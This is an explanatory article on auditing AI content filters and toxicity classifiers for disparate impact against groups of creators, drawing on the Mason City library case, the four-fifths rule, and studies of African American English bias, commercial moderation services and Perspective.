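# Auditing AI content filters for disparate impact with songs, books and films

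## What a filter audit measures, and why auditors use published works

A content filter scores text, sound or images against a content policy and blocks or flags anything that scores above a limit. Social networks, chatbot companies and some schools use filters to decide what people may see, post or generate. An audit for disparate impact checks whether a filter wrongly blocks one group's work more often than another's. Auditors can test this by running the filter on published songs, books and film scripts, because publishers, librarians and ratings boards have already documented who made them and which audiences they suit.

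In an invented example, two songs tell nearly the same story, in which a man finds his wife with a rival, shoots the rival and goes to prison. One is a country ballad by a white singer and the other is a rap track by a Black singer. Neither carries a warning label. A filter passes the ballad and flags the rap track. The filter may be biased, but the rap track is also twice as long, contains a swear word and is narrated by the killer, and any of these differences could have raised its score. Most of the work in an audit is separating such explanations.

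### How a filter reaches a decision

A typical text filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. A model trained on many labelled examples then computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category in the policy, such as violence or sexual content. If a score exceeds the threshold the operator has set for that category, the system flags the text and then acts on the flag, for example by deleting the text, showing a warning screen, refusing a request or sending the text to a human reviewer's queue.

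Many filters are toxicity classifiers, trained to score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is likely to seem to readers. Their scores depend on who labelled the training examples. This is one reason researchers have looked for bias against African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

Suppose the ballad scores 0.64 for violence, the rap track scores 0.72 and the threshold is 0.70. The filter flags only the rap track, although the scores differ by just 0.08. It would have flagged both songs at a threshold of 0.60 and passed both at 0.80. Two other songs might score 0.20 and 0.55, and both would pass despite the much larger difference. An auditor therefore wants the scores as well as the flags, because the flags alone don't show how close each work came to the threshold.

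Some filters give no score. A school or company can ask a chatbot whether a text breaks a rule and act on the answer. The auditor can then only repeat the question many times and count how often the answer is yes.

Filters now sit at several points between a writer and an audience. On social platforms, they screen what users post. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) recounts how many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In a chatbot, one filter may check the user's request before the model answers and another may check the answer before the user sees it, so a songwriter who asks for help with a murder ballad can be refused at either point. Schools have also used a chatbot to screen library books.

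### The Iowa library books

In May 2023 Iowa's governor signed Senate File 496, which required school library books to be "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act" (The Gazette, 2023). The Mason City Community School District had about three months to comply. Its assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, told The Gazette that staff could not feasibly read every book.

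Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) describes the district's procedure. Administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books, then removed from the list those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT: "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" ChatGPT answered yes for 19 titles, including Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and staff moved them all into storage.

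In her defence, Exman told Fox News that the law made individual teachers and librarians criminally liable, and that ChatGPT did not have the final say. She also checked its answers against her own knowledge of some of the books, and a teacher librarian found nothing surprising in the final list. Exman considered the sex-act test more objective than the "age appropriate" one.

The answers were less stable than that suggests. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT which of the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", it put only four in that class, six under mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and nine under little or no explicit sexual content. Part of the disagreement may come from the magazine's wording, which differs from the statute's. But ChatGPT also gave contradictory answers when the magazine asked repeatedly about Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*. The district's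 question gave only a book's title, so each answer depended on what the model had learned about the book in training. Current models can read a whole novel, which removes that weakness but does not answer a broader objection. In *AI Harm Report*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Schroeder and Winters doubt that software can accurately judge context, propriety and artistic merit.

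A list of removed books cannot show whether the procedure fell harder on some authors than on others. Fortune (2023) named Walker, Morrison and Maya Angelou, all Black women, among the writers whose books were removed, but an auditor would also need to know which books ChatGPT passed. Even the number of those is uncertain, because accounts differ on how many books were checked: Exman said just over 40, while Schroeder and Winters said 50. The starting list also held books that people had already complained about, so if past complaints fell unevenly on different authors, the list was uneven before anyone consulted ChatGPT.

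### False positives, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An audit needs some outside judgement of whether each work should have passed the filter. This is the reference standard, and an age rating is one example. A work that should pass by that standard is an acceptable work. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable works that the filter flags:

false positive rate = acceptable works flagged ÷ all acceptable works

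The audit compares flag rates only for acceptable works because raw flag rates can make correct flags look like errors. If one group's catalogue contains more songs that break the policy, a filter that works perfectly will flag more of that group's songs.

A gap in false positive rates may amount to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone burdens one group more than another, whatever the intent behind it. US lawyers contrast this with disparate treatment, which National Law Review defines as an employer intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race. Telling a filter to block rap by Black artists would be disparate treatment, while training it on skewed examples and never checking the results could produce disparate impact. Filter audits nearly always concern disparate impact because auditors can observe a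 filter's outcomes but not the motives behind it.

The best-known rule of thumb for how large a gap should cause concern comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). For a filter, passing a song is the natural counterpart of hiring an applicant. The table applies the rule to two imaginary filters, each tested on 100 acceptable songs from group A and 100 from group B.

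| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Pass rates | Ratio of pass rates | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 10 | 30 | 90% and 70% | 0.78 | Yes |
| Lenient filter | 1 | 6 | 99% and 94% | 0.95 | No |

The strict filter fails the test, but the lenient filter passes it easily, although it wrongly flags group B six times as often as group A. When a filter lets nearly everything through, both groups' pass rates are close to 100 percent, so their ratio is close to 1. A filter could flag no songs from group A and 20 of the 100 from group B and still just meet the four-fifths rule. Employers often reject most applicants, whereas most filters let most works through, so the rule works poorly for filters, and an auditor who relies on it alone will miss large gaps.

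The EEOC's text allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A difference too small to fail the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If a filter flags one of ten songs from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.78, the same as for the strict filter above, but chance could easily produce a difference of two songs.

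### Where the law stands in late 2026

In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its hiring guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The change closest to a case like Mason City's came in July, when the U.S. Department of Education (2026) issued a final rule removing disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes.

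The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has gone further and will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods.

The statutes have not changed. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, and that neither an agency nor the president can repeal it. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. But because Title VII concerns jobs, it would be little help to a songwriter whose lyrics a platform keeps blocking. For now, an American audit of a content filter is mainly a source of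 public evidence.

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess at least once a year the systemic risks created by their services and algorithmic systems, including negative effects on freedom of expression and non-discrimination. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a tenth of its population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, drew on reports from 25 such services for its annual review. Providers must publish their risk assessments and undergo a yearly independent audit. Under the Union's audit rules, the auditor should reach a high but not absolute level of confidence.

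An audit of this kind examines whether a company has met its legal obligations. It need not produce a false positive rate for each group, since Article 34 lists discrimination as a risk without prescribing a way to measure it. The company also chooses its auditor, which limits the audit's independence. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that the social network X hired a different auditor after FTI Consulting gave relatively critical opinions on it. Outside researchers can test a filter without being chosen by the company, but they need access to the filter and suitable material to run through it.

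### What published works offer, and what they lack

The FTC's case against disparate impact is mostly legal, but it includes a factual objection that any auditor has to answer. Quoting Justice Clarence Thomas, the agency argues that a disparity found at an institution may reflect differences that exist outside it. Statisticians would call such a difference a confound, meaning a feature that differs between groups and also affects flagging, so an observer can mistake its effect for an effect of group. Length is a possible confound in the example of the two songs. If the rap tracks in a sample are longer than the ballads, and longer lyrics give the filter more chances to find something objectionable, rap will collect more flags even if the filter responds only to length.

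One remedy is to compare matched works, which are pairs of works, one from each group, chosen because they are similar on measured features. For example, the auditor looks for a rap track and a ballad with similar lengths, plots and amounts of swearing, and repeats the search until there are enough pairs. Matching controls for the features the auditor measured, but the works may still differ in others.

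Published works suit this method better than social media posts, first because their authorship is usually on record. Audits of posts often have to guess who wrote them. The FTC criticizes a similar guess in lending cases, where analysts infer race from surnames and addresses. The agency has a point, because an error in assigning people to groups becomes an error in the measured gap. A singer's or novelist's background is often publicly known. Catalogues add the year, genre and country, which an auditor needs to draw a fair sample and find matches.

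Many works also come with a judgement about their suitability that predates the audit, such as a film's age rating. For a post, the auditor normally has to pay people to judge it, and they may share the prejudices of the people who labelled the filter's training data. Acceptance by an audience is also evidence of suitability, though weaker. If radio stations have played a song for decades, a filter that blocks its lyrics contradicts a settled public judgement, but it may still be following the operator's policy, which may be stricter for good reasons. Published works also make an audit easier to repeat, because a second team can look up the same novel, whereas users delete posts.

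Published works also have serious disadvantages. Editors standardise spelling and cut what they think readers will not accept, so dialect in a printed novel may look different from dialect in a text message. Publishers and record labels choose what to release, and if they demand tamer material from some groups than from others, the published works will make a filter look fairer than it is.

A work's fame can also skew an audit's results. If *Beloved* appeared many times in a model's training data, the model may respond to the book's standing as a classic, or to its history of complaints, and hardly at all to the words on the page. In Mason City, ChatGPT was given only the title. A pupil's short story has no such reputation, so a filter's results on prize-winning novels are poor evidence of how it would treat the story.

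## What earlier audits of toxicity classifiers found

Researchers have audited toxicity classifiers mostly with tweets and online comments, and rarely with songs or books. Their results give a first idea of how large the gaps between groups can be. Several of these gaps have more than one possible explanation, so the studies' designs matter as much as their numbers.

### Tweets in African American English

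Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five collections of labelled tweets of the kind developers use to build classifiers. In each, people had marked tweets as racist, sexist, hateful, harassing or otherwise abusive. The collections ranged from 6,909 to 91,951 tweets. On each one, they trained a simple classifier that weighs sequences of one to three words. They kept it simple because they expected any bias to come from the labelled tweets, and a pretrained model might have added bias of its own.

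Davidson and colleagues then needed tweets by Black and by white writers, but Twitter did not record its users' race, so they used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from tweets with a known location. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had used census figures for the neighbourhood where each tweet originated to work out which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Their model could then estimate how much of any tweet's language belonged to each group. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80 percent on either the Black or the white scale. This gave them 1.1 million "Black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. These labels describe the language of the tweets, not necessarily the race of the writers.

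The table shows how often each of the five classifiers gave its most frequent negative label to tweets from the two sets.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowdworkers, nearly half of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
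| Two researchers | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| A research team | Harassing | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The racism label was the exception. The two classifiers with this label hardly ever used it, and used it no more often for Black-aligned tweets.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that inferred dialect is a weak stand-in for race. Not all Black Americans write in AAE, and some people who write in it are not Black. The 80 percent rule also drops many people who switch between AAE and standard English, which leaves the most strongly marked language in the Black-aligned set. The dialect model sorts tweets by their words, so if some of those words also raise a classifier's score, the sorting itself produces part of the gap.

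### What a gap in flags can mean

Nobody had judged whether the tweets in the two sets were abusive, so the table gives raw flag rates, not false positive rates. The classifiers may have wrongly flagged AAE, or the Black-aligned set may have contained more language that annotators consider abusive. Davidson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. One keyword was the form of the n-word that ends in -a, which many Black speakers use casually. It appeared in 2.25 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones.

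The classifier trained on the US crowdworkers' labels classified 58 percent of the Black-aligned tweets containing this word as hate speech, against 65 percent of the white-aligned ones. It classified nearly all the others in both sets as offensive. A platform that blocked both categories would therefore have treated the word almost identically whoever used it. The burden would still have fallen mainly on Black-aligned users, who used the word fifteen times as often, and that fits the definition of disparate impact. But those flags were errors only if the word was acceptable in those tweets, which this dataset can't be used to determine.

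Other classifiers did treat Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets differently when they contained the same keyword. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the activists' labels marked 35 percent of the Black-aligned tweets and 29 percent of the white-aligned tweets as sexist. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the bias tends to persist among tweets with the same keyword, though it is usually smaller. They added that a firm answer would require reliable labels for both race and abuse.

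### Bias in the labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues traced part of the gap to the people who label training data. They found that tweets with markers of African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labeled toxic in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or came from a user who self-identified as African American. The comparison by self-identified race does not depend on inferred dialect, so the dialect model alone cannot have created the gap.

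They then asked annotators to label tweets in AAE and told some of them about the dialect first. Those who were told were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive. The information may have corrected a misreading or made people reluctant to criticise, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, the label depended partly on what the annotator knew, and most annotators of training data see a tweet with no information about its writer. An auditor who pays such annotators to judge posts has the same problem, because a filter that copies their misreadings will look accurate.

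Using expert annotators does not reliably remove the bias. The activists in the table had joined the labelling project because of their knowledge of sexism and racism, yet the classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets twice as often. Part of the bias may also arise before labelling. Researchers often collect tweets by searching for offensive keywords, and in the collection behind the largest gap, some of the keywords that returned the most tweets were common in AAE. Even careful annotators would then have produced a dataset in which AAE and offensive language often occurred together.

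Outsiders cannot trace bias in this way for Perspective, the toxicity classifier that researchers have used most. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. Researchers can show that Perspective over-flags AAE, but they cannot establish whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

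### Dialect in writing and in speech

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and five other ready-made tools on writing and speech. Two of the five were versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, including one designed to reduce bias. The other three rate how positive or negative a text sounds.

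The written material was 500 tweets, half of them in AAE. The speech came from automatic captions of 634 YouTube film reviews and from transcripts of interviews, 142 with Black speakers and 39 with white speakers from central Ohio. The researchers chose single-speaker reviews of highly praised films so that arguments and negative opinions would not raise the toxicity scores. They then counted how many expressions from an AAE dictionary of more than 1,800 entries appeared in each tweet or sentence.

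The clearest gap was on Twitter. Perspective gave the highest-scoring fifth of tweets with none of these expressions at least 0.25, compared with at least about 0.55 for the highest-scoring fifth of tweets with one or more. The gaps were smaller for YouTube captions and interviews. Swearing does not seem to explain the gaps, because the results barely changed when the researchers excluded everything containing a swear word.

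Spelling may explain part of the difference between writing and speech. People who tweet can spell words as they pronounce them, but captioning software and professional transcribers mostly use standard spelling. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. The standard version of Detoxify gave the same two sentences 0.03 and 0.76, and the version designed to reduce bias gave them 0.02 and 0.53. A song's score could likewise depend on how the transcriber spelled its lyrics.

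The researchers' own totals show a weakness in the dictionary count. The white speakers used more "AAE expressions" per interview than the Black speakers (480 versus 434). On YouTube, the reviewers whom the researchers took to be Black used 43 percent more per video, but their reviews were also longer, and the rate per sentence was about 1.03 in both groups. This is probably because many dictionary entries are spelled like ordinary English words, and a simple count includes them whatever their meaning.

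The results for speech therefore compare sentences with and without certain words, and provide little evidence about differences between Black and white speakers. Length is again a possible confound, because longer sentences are more likely to contain one of the words. Resende and colleagues accounted for grammar, word categories and meaning in further analyses, and still found higher toxicity scores for heavy use of AAE expressions. But an auditor who wants to measure dialect in novels or lyrics should first check that the measure can distinguish Black from white writers, using texts whose authorship is known.

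### Commercial services that err in both directions

An audit that uses labelled texts can separate wrong flags from correct ones. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services this way between March and August 2024. They sent more than five million queries drawn from four datasets already labelled for hate speech, so they could calculate both the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of hateful texts that a filter passes).

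The table gives both rates for two of the datasets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long online comments in which any abuse is mostly explicit, while many posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus express prejudice by implication.

| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | Social Bias: false positives | Social Bias: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
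| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service caught nearly all the abuse in Civil Comments, but it also flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. Perspective wrongly flagged 3 percent of acceptable texts in one dataset and 22 percent in another. In a third dataset, made up of short posts, its rate was 42 percent, and no service's rate was below 41 percent. A filter's false positive rate thus depends on the kind of text, so its rate on online comments is weak evidence of how it would handle song lyrics.

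A classifier can also score well because it was trained on the test data. In *Watching the Watchers*, a preliminary version of the audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected this of Amazon's service because its performance on the test comments was close to perfect.

The services over-flagged texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, along with reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. They seemed to react to words such as "gay" and "Jews", and a test with swapped identity words largely confirmed this. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. All five services also missed a good deal of hate that used no slurs.

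However, these groups are defined by whom a text is about, not by who wrote it. A white novelist's book about slavery would count as a text about Black people, while a Black singer's love song probably would not. The audit gives good reason to expect problems for works that discuss identity, but it does not measure a gap between groups of creators.

Two of the researchers also read 928 apparent false positives and 1,086 apparent false negatives. They judged that 13 percent of Perspective's false positives were actually hateful, as were 10 percent of OpenAI's and 2 or 3 percent of the other services'. They judged 7 to 12 percent of the false negatives harmless, depending on the service. Some of the measured errors were therefore errors in the labels. If labeling errors are more common for one group's texts, they can create or hide a gap between groups.

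### Slurs and educational messages on Twitch

An audit can also use the operator's own rules as its reference standard. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) did this with AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch and holds flagged messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. The researchers opened private streams and used bots to send more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others.

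To find out what AutoMod responded to, the researchers picked 110 offensive messages that it had missed and that contained no slurs. They replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur for the same group and sent the messages again. AutoMod blocked all 110.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod flags acceptable messages. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when a speaker clearly uses them "in an empowering way". The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that contained no slurs and had the language model GPT-4o write educational or empowering messages that used them. AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of these messages at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest setting.

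These percentages are strong evidence that AutoMod reacted to phrases with little regard for context, contrary to Twitch's stated policy. A memoir that quotes racist abuse to condemn it would face the same risk from a similar filter. The percentages do not describe educational messages in general, because the researchers built every message around a phrase they expected to cause problems.

The researchers also found that some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch removes certain slurs at an earlier stage. In the set of hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, 55 percent disappeared this way. The researchers noticed this only because they compared everything they had sent with everything that came out. Twitch also repeatedly banned their automated accounts, so they had to create about 30. An auditor who ignores such losses may attribute decisions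 to a filter that never received the text.

### A comment classifier meets song lyrics

The closest precedent for an audit with songs was a by-product of research on crime. In *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), Talas and Hutchings used Perspective to score 1,888 posts containing lyrics from Hack Forums, a large cybercrime forum. Many contained rap verses that users had written for online contests, and others contained lyrics from popular songs. The scores clustered at the two extremes, around 0.05 and 0.85.

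Perspective was an odd tool for this material. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a conversation, but a person listening to a boast or threat in a rap verse is not in a conversation. In rap battles, performers also compete by insulting each other.

The study cannot show how often Perspective wrongly flagged lyrics. To limit their exposure to disturbing material, the researchers hand-labelled only 120 posts, all with scores below 0.75. They judged 54 normal and 52 insulting. The insulting posts scored higher on average, though the two ranges overlapped. This sample can reveal insulting lyrics that received low scores, but it excludes any harmless lyrics that received very high scores. The researchers also did not compare groups of artists.

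The researchers' most useful finding was that text had no effect on a post's score if at least 501 characters came before it. They discovered this after an error in which a post full of swearing scored only 0.18. Its writer had put a few mild remarks before the lyrics, and when the researchers deleted them, the score rose to 0.63. They then added harmless text of different lengths to the beginning of other posts to find the cutoff. Even 501 blank spaces fixed the score at 0.14, whatever followed.

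Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, although it accepted much longer ones and gave no warning. More than three-quarters of the lyric posts exceeded that length. A song with a clean first verse and a violent second one could therefore pass, but be blocked if the verses were swapped. If strong language tends to come earlier in one genre than in another, the limit would produce a gap in scores between the genres even when their complete lyrics are equally strong. An auditor who matched songs on their complete lyrics would not notice the cause.

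### Filters that change or disappear

Perspective also changed while researchers were relying on it. Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers or a full record of changes, according to a 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues of 241 papers that used or studied the classifier. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore a well-known set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts that had earlier counted as toxic no longer did, and only 232 were newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent.

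A change of this size could ruin a comparison between groups. If an auditor scored country songs in March and rap songs in September, an update in between could create a gap or conceal one. Filters do not always change so quickly. In the audit of five services, the researchers repeated two experiments after about three months and got consistent results. But an auditor cannot count on such stability. OpenAI, for instance, offers its latest moderation model under a single name and can replace the model behind that name.

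Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. As of early December 2026, existing users can still use the classifier, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February, so a new auditor can no longer begin a study with it. To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study how the classifier behaved, but not to find out how it would have scored a new song.

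For new projects, the same researchers recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep in a fixed version. This makes an audit repeatable, though its results may not hold for the commercial filter a platform uses. An auditor who needs to test a commercial service should score both groups' works over the same short period, in mixed order, and save each score with its date and any version number the service provides.

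## Choosing works, assigning them to groups and deciding which should pass

Before running a filter, an auditor has to choose a list of works, a rule for assigning them to groups and a reference standard for which works should pass. A poor choice of any of these can create or hide a gap between groups, however the filter behaves. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) audited five filters with a collection that included thousands of film and television plots. They built the collection almost entirely from public records, which kept costs low but brought in the records' biases.

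### Which list to draw from

Large audiences know the works in charts and most-watched lists, so wrongly blocking them affects many people. But these lists leave out most of what artists release, and hits may differ in content from other songs. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2023), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, used a trained classifier to search for sexist passages in 377,808 English-language songs from 1960 to 2009. They found that sexist content increased over time, especially among male artists and among songs in the Billboard charts. An auditor comparing men's and women's songs might therefore find a different gap in raw flags when using only hits than when using whole catalogues, even with the same filter.

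Combining two lists can also lose many works. Betti and colleagues searched a larger database for 24,180 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, matching title and artist approximately, and found 10,798, or 45 percent. They found 60 percent of the top-ten songs. Such losses do little harm if they affect both groups alike, but if matching fails more often for, say, songs with guest performers, it will remove more songs from genres in which guests are common. An auditor should report how many works each group had in the original list and how many remained after matching.

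The larger database was the WASABI Song Corpus, which Fell, Cabrio and colleagues (2019) describe in *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me*. It covers 2.1 million songs, but unevenly. About 76 percent are in English, more than half date from 2000 or later, and only about half have a genre label. Country makes up 5.2 percent and hip hop 4.5 percent, so a simple random sample of 1,000 songs would contain only about 52 country songs and 45 hip-hop songs. An auditor can get larger groups by sampling each genre separately, and can avoid comparing ballads from the 1970s with rap from the 2020s by taking the same number of songs per decade from each genre.

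Library catalogues and award lists are the obvious sources for books. A catalogue depends on what librarians bought and later removed. Award lists favour the kinds of books that publishers submit and juries admire, and the winners are often famous enough for a language model to recognise.

Proebsting and colleagues started with the top 10,000 television shows and films on The Movie Database, an online catalogue, in summer 2024 and kept English-language works released in the United States. An auditor who uses a "top" list should find out what the ranking measures, because a list ranked by audience score could omit some films about women that a list ranked by earnings would include. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), a study of Hollywood films from 1900 to 2024, found that films with a higher share of women in the cast had slightly lower audience ratings but earned no less profit. The difference in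 ratings was concentrated in action films and thrillers, whose audiences on rating platforms are the most heavily male.

A long list of songs may represent very few artists. In *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics*, Sticco (2026) had a language model rate the sexual content of 1,259 reggaeton songs by 12 artists, with 43 to 211 songs from each. The artists' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.14 for Camilo to 0.56 for the duo Plan B. Replacing one prolific artist with another could therefore noticeably change the estimated average for the genre. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a genre should include many artists and limit the number of songs from each.

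Some collections contain works chosen for their content. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) looked for songs with themes such as violence, drugs and gangs, and added milder mainstream songs for contrast. Annotators labelled 29 percent of the song segments toxic, but because of this selection, the figure does not estimate how common such content is in Punjabi music. Comparing flag rates for these songs with those for a random sample of English pop would be misleading. The Mason City school district's list of challenged books had the same weakness.

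### Full text or synopsis

Proebsting and colleagues sent the filters synopses instead of scripts. For films, they used plot summaries from Wikipedia. For the first season of each television show, they collected short episode overviews from The Movie Database, longer ones from Wikipedia and the longest from IMDb users. Synopses are free, easy to collect in large numbers and similar to the story outlines a writer might ask a chatbot to produce.

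However, a synopsis contains hardly any of the writer's own language. Wikipedia's editors summarise plots in fairly neutral standard English, whether the characters speak AAE, Glaswegian or courtly English, and they leave out most of the swearing. An audit with synopses can show how a filter reacts to plots about a group, but an auditor who suspects bias against a group's dialect needs the scripts, novels or lyrics themselves.

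Full texts take more work. Sticco downloaded lyrics from the website Genius, but some entries had no lyrics and others included text from the web page. He fixed these by hand using three other lyrics sites. Copyright also makes audits harder to repeat. Neither Fell and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues could publish the lyrics they had used, so anyone repeating their work has to collect the texts again and may find a different transcription. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing a checksum for each text, a short code that changes if even one character changes, so that a second team can check whether it has exactly the same version.

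### What makes a work belong to a group

An auditor can assign a work to a group by its author, subject, dialect or audience, and these rules often give different results. Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple* is by a Black woman, is about Black women and is written largely in AAE, so the first three rules put it in the same group. Steven Spielberg directed the 1985 film adaptation, so an auditor who classified films by director would put it in a different group from the book.

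Classifying works by author suits an audit of whether a filter burdens a group's artists. But songs and films have many contributors, and the auditor must decide which counts. Betti and colleagues used the performer's gender, although many singers perform lyrics that someone else wrote. They labelled a band male or female if all its members were, and mixed otherwise. They left out solo artists whose gender the database did not record, and any band with such a member. Obscure artists are probably the most likely to lack this record, so the rule may have skewed the sample towards famous artists.

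Dialect requires a more reliable measure than the dictionary count that Resende and colleagues used. A work's audience is even harder to determine, because few catalogues record who reads or listens to it. An auditor can use a substitute, such as a radio station's format or a list of films recommended to gay teenagers, but such a list reflects the opinion of whoever compiled it.

Proebsting and colleagues classified works mostly by subject, using nine identities: men, women, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. For films they relied mainly on Wikipedia's categories, which volunteer editors assign. For television they also used tags that IMDb's users had added to episodes. The table shows how films received each tag.

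| Tag | Films that received it | Number of films |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Films on a site that lists those passing the Bechdel test, in which two named women talk to each other about something other than a man | 2,417 |
| Men | Films about brothers, kings, princes, or fathers and their children, and films from a Reddit list | 330 |
| Non-white | African-American, Chinese and Mexican films, films about Asian Americans or Native Americans, films set in the Middle East, and similar categories | 1,000 |
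| White | Films set in a European country and not tagged non-white | 239 |
| LGBT | Films in LGBT-related categories | 351 |
| Straight | American romantic comedies without an LGBT tag | 383 |
| Christian | Films about Christianity | 213 |
| Non-Christian | Films about Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Sikhism, Satanism, Voodoo and other beliefs | 183 |
| Disability | Films about physical disability, autism, mental disorders and related subjects | 439 |

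Proebsting and colleagues deliberately grouped works by subject. Casting a Black actor does not make a film about Black people, and Wikipedia's instructions for the category "African-American films" warn editors not to include every film with Black stars or a Black director. They argue that if editors or users single out a film as related to an identity, that identity probably matters in the film. This is reasonable, but it means their audit mainly concerns stories about groups and cannot show how the filters treat films by Black screenwriters or gay directors.

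Some of the paired groups are also poorly matched. The straight films are all romantic comedies, while the LGBT films can be of any genre, so a filter that flags fewer comedies than dramas would seem to favour straight people. A drama about a white family in Ohio gets no racial tag, but a war film set in France normally counts as white. The non-Christian group combines films about Judaism and Buddhism with films about Satanism and Voodoo, and many of the latter are probably horror films. This mixture matters because non-Christian works were among those the filters wrongly flagged most often.

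### A check that does not cover the films

Proebsting and colleagues used word lists to tag texts by identity in three other collections, made up of forum posts, tweets and test texts from OpenAI. For each identity, they listed neutral terms, slang and slurs, removed words with other common meanings, such as "black", and tagged any text that contained a listed term. They tested this method on online comments that people had already labelled by identity. The tags matched the human labels 93 percent of the time for men, the lowest of the nine identities, and 99.8 percent for straight people, the highest.

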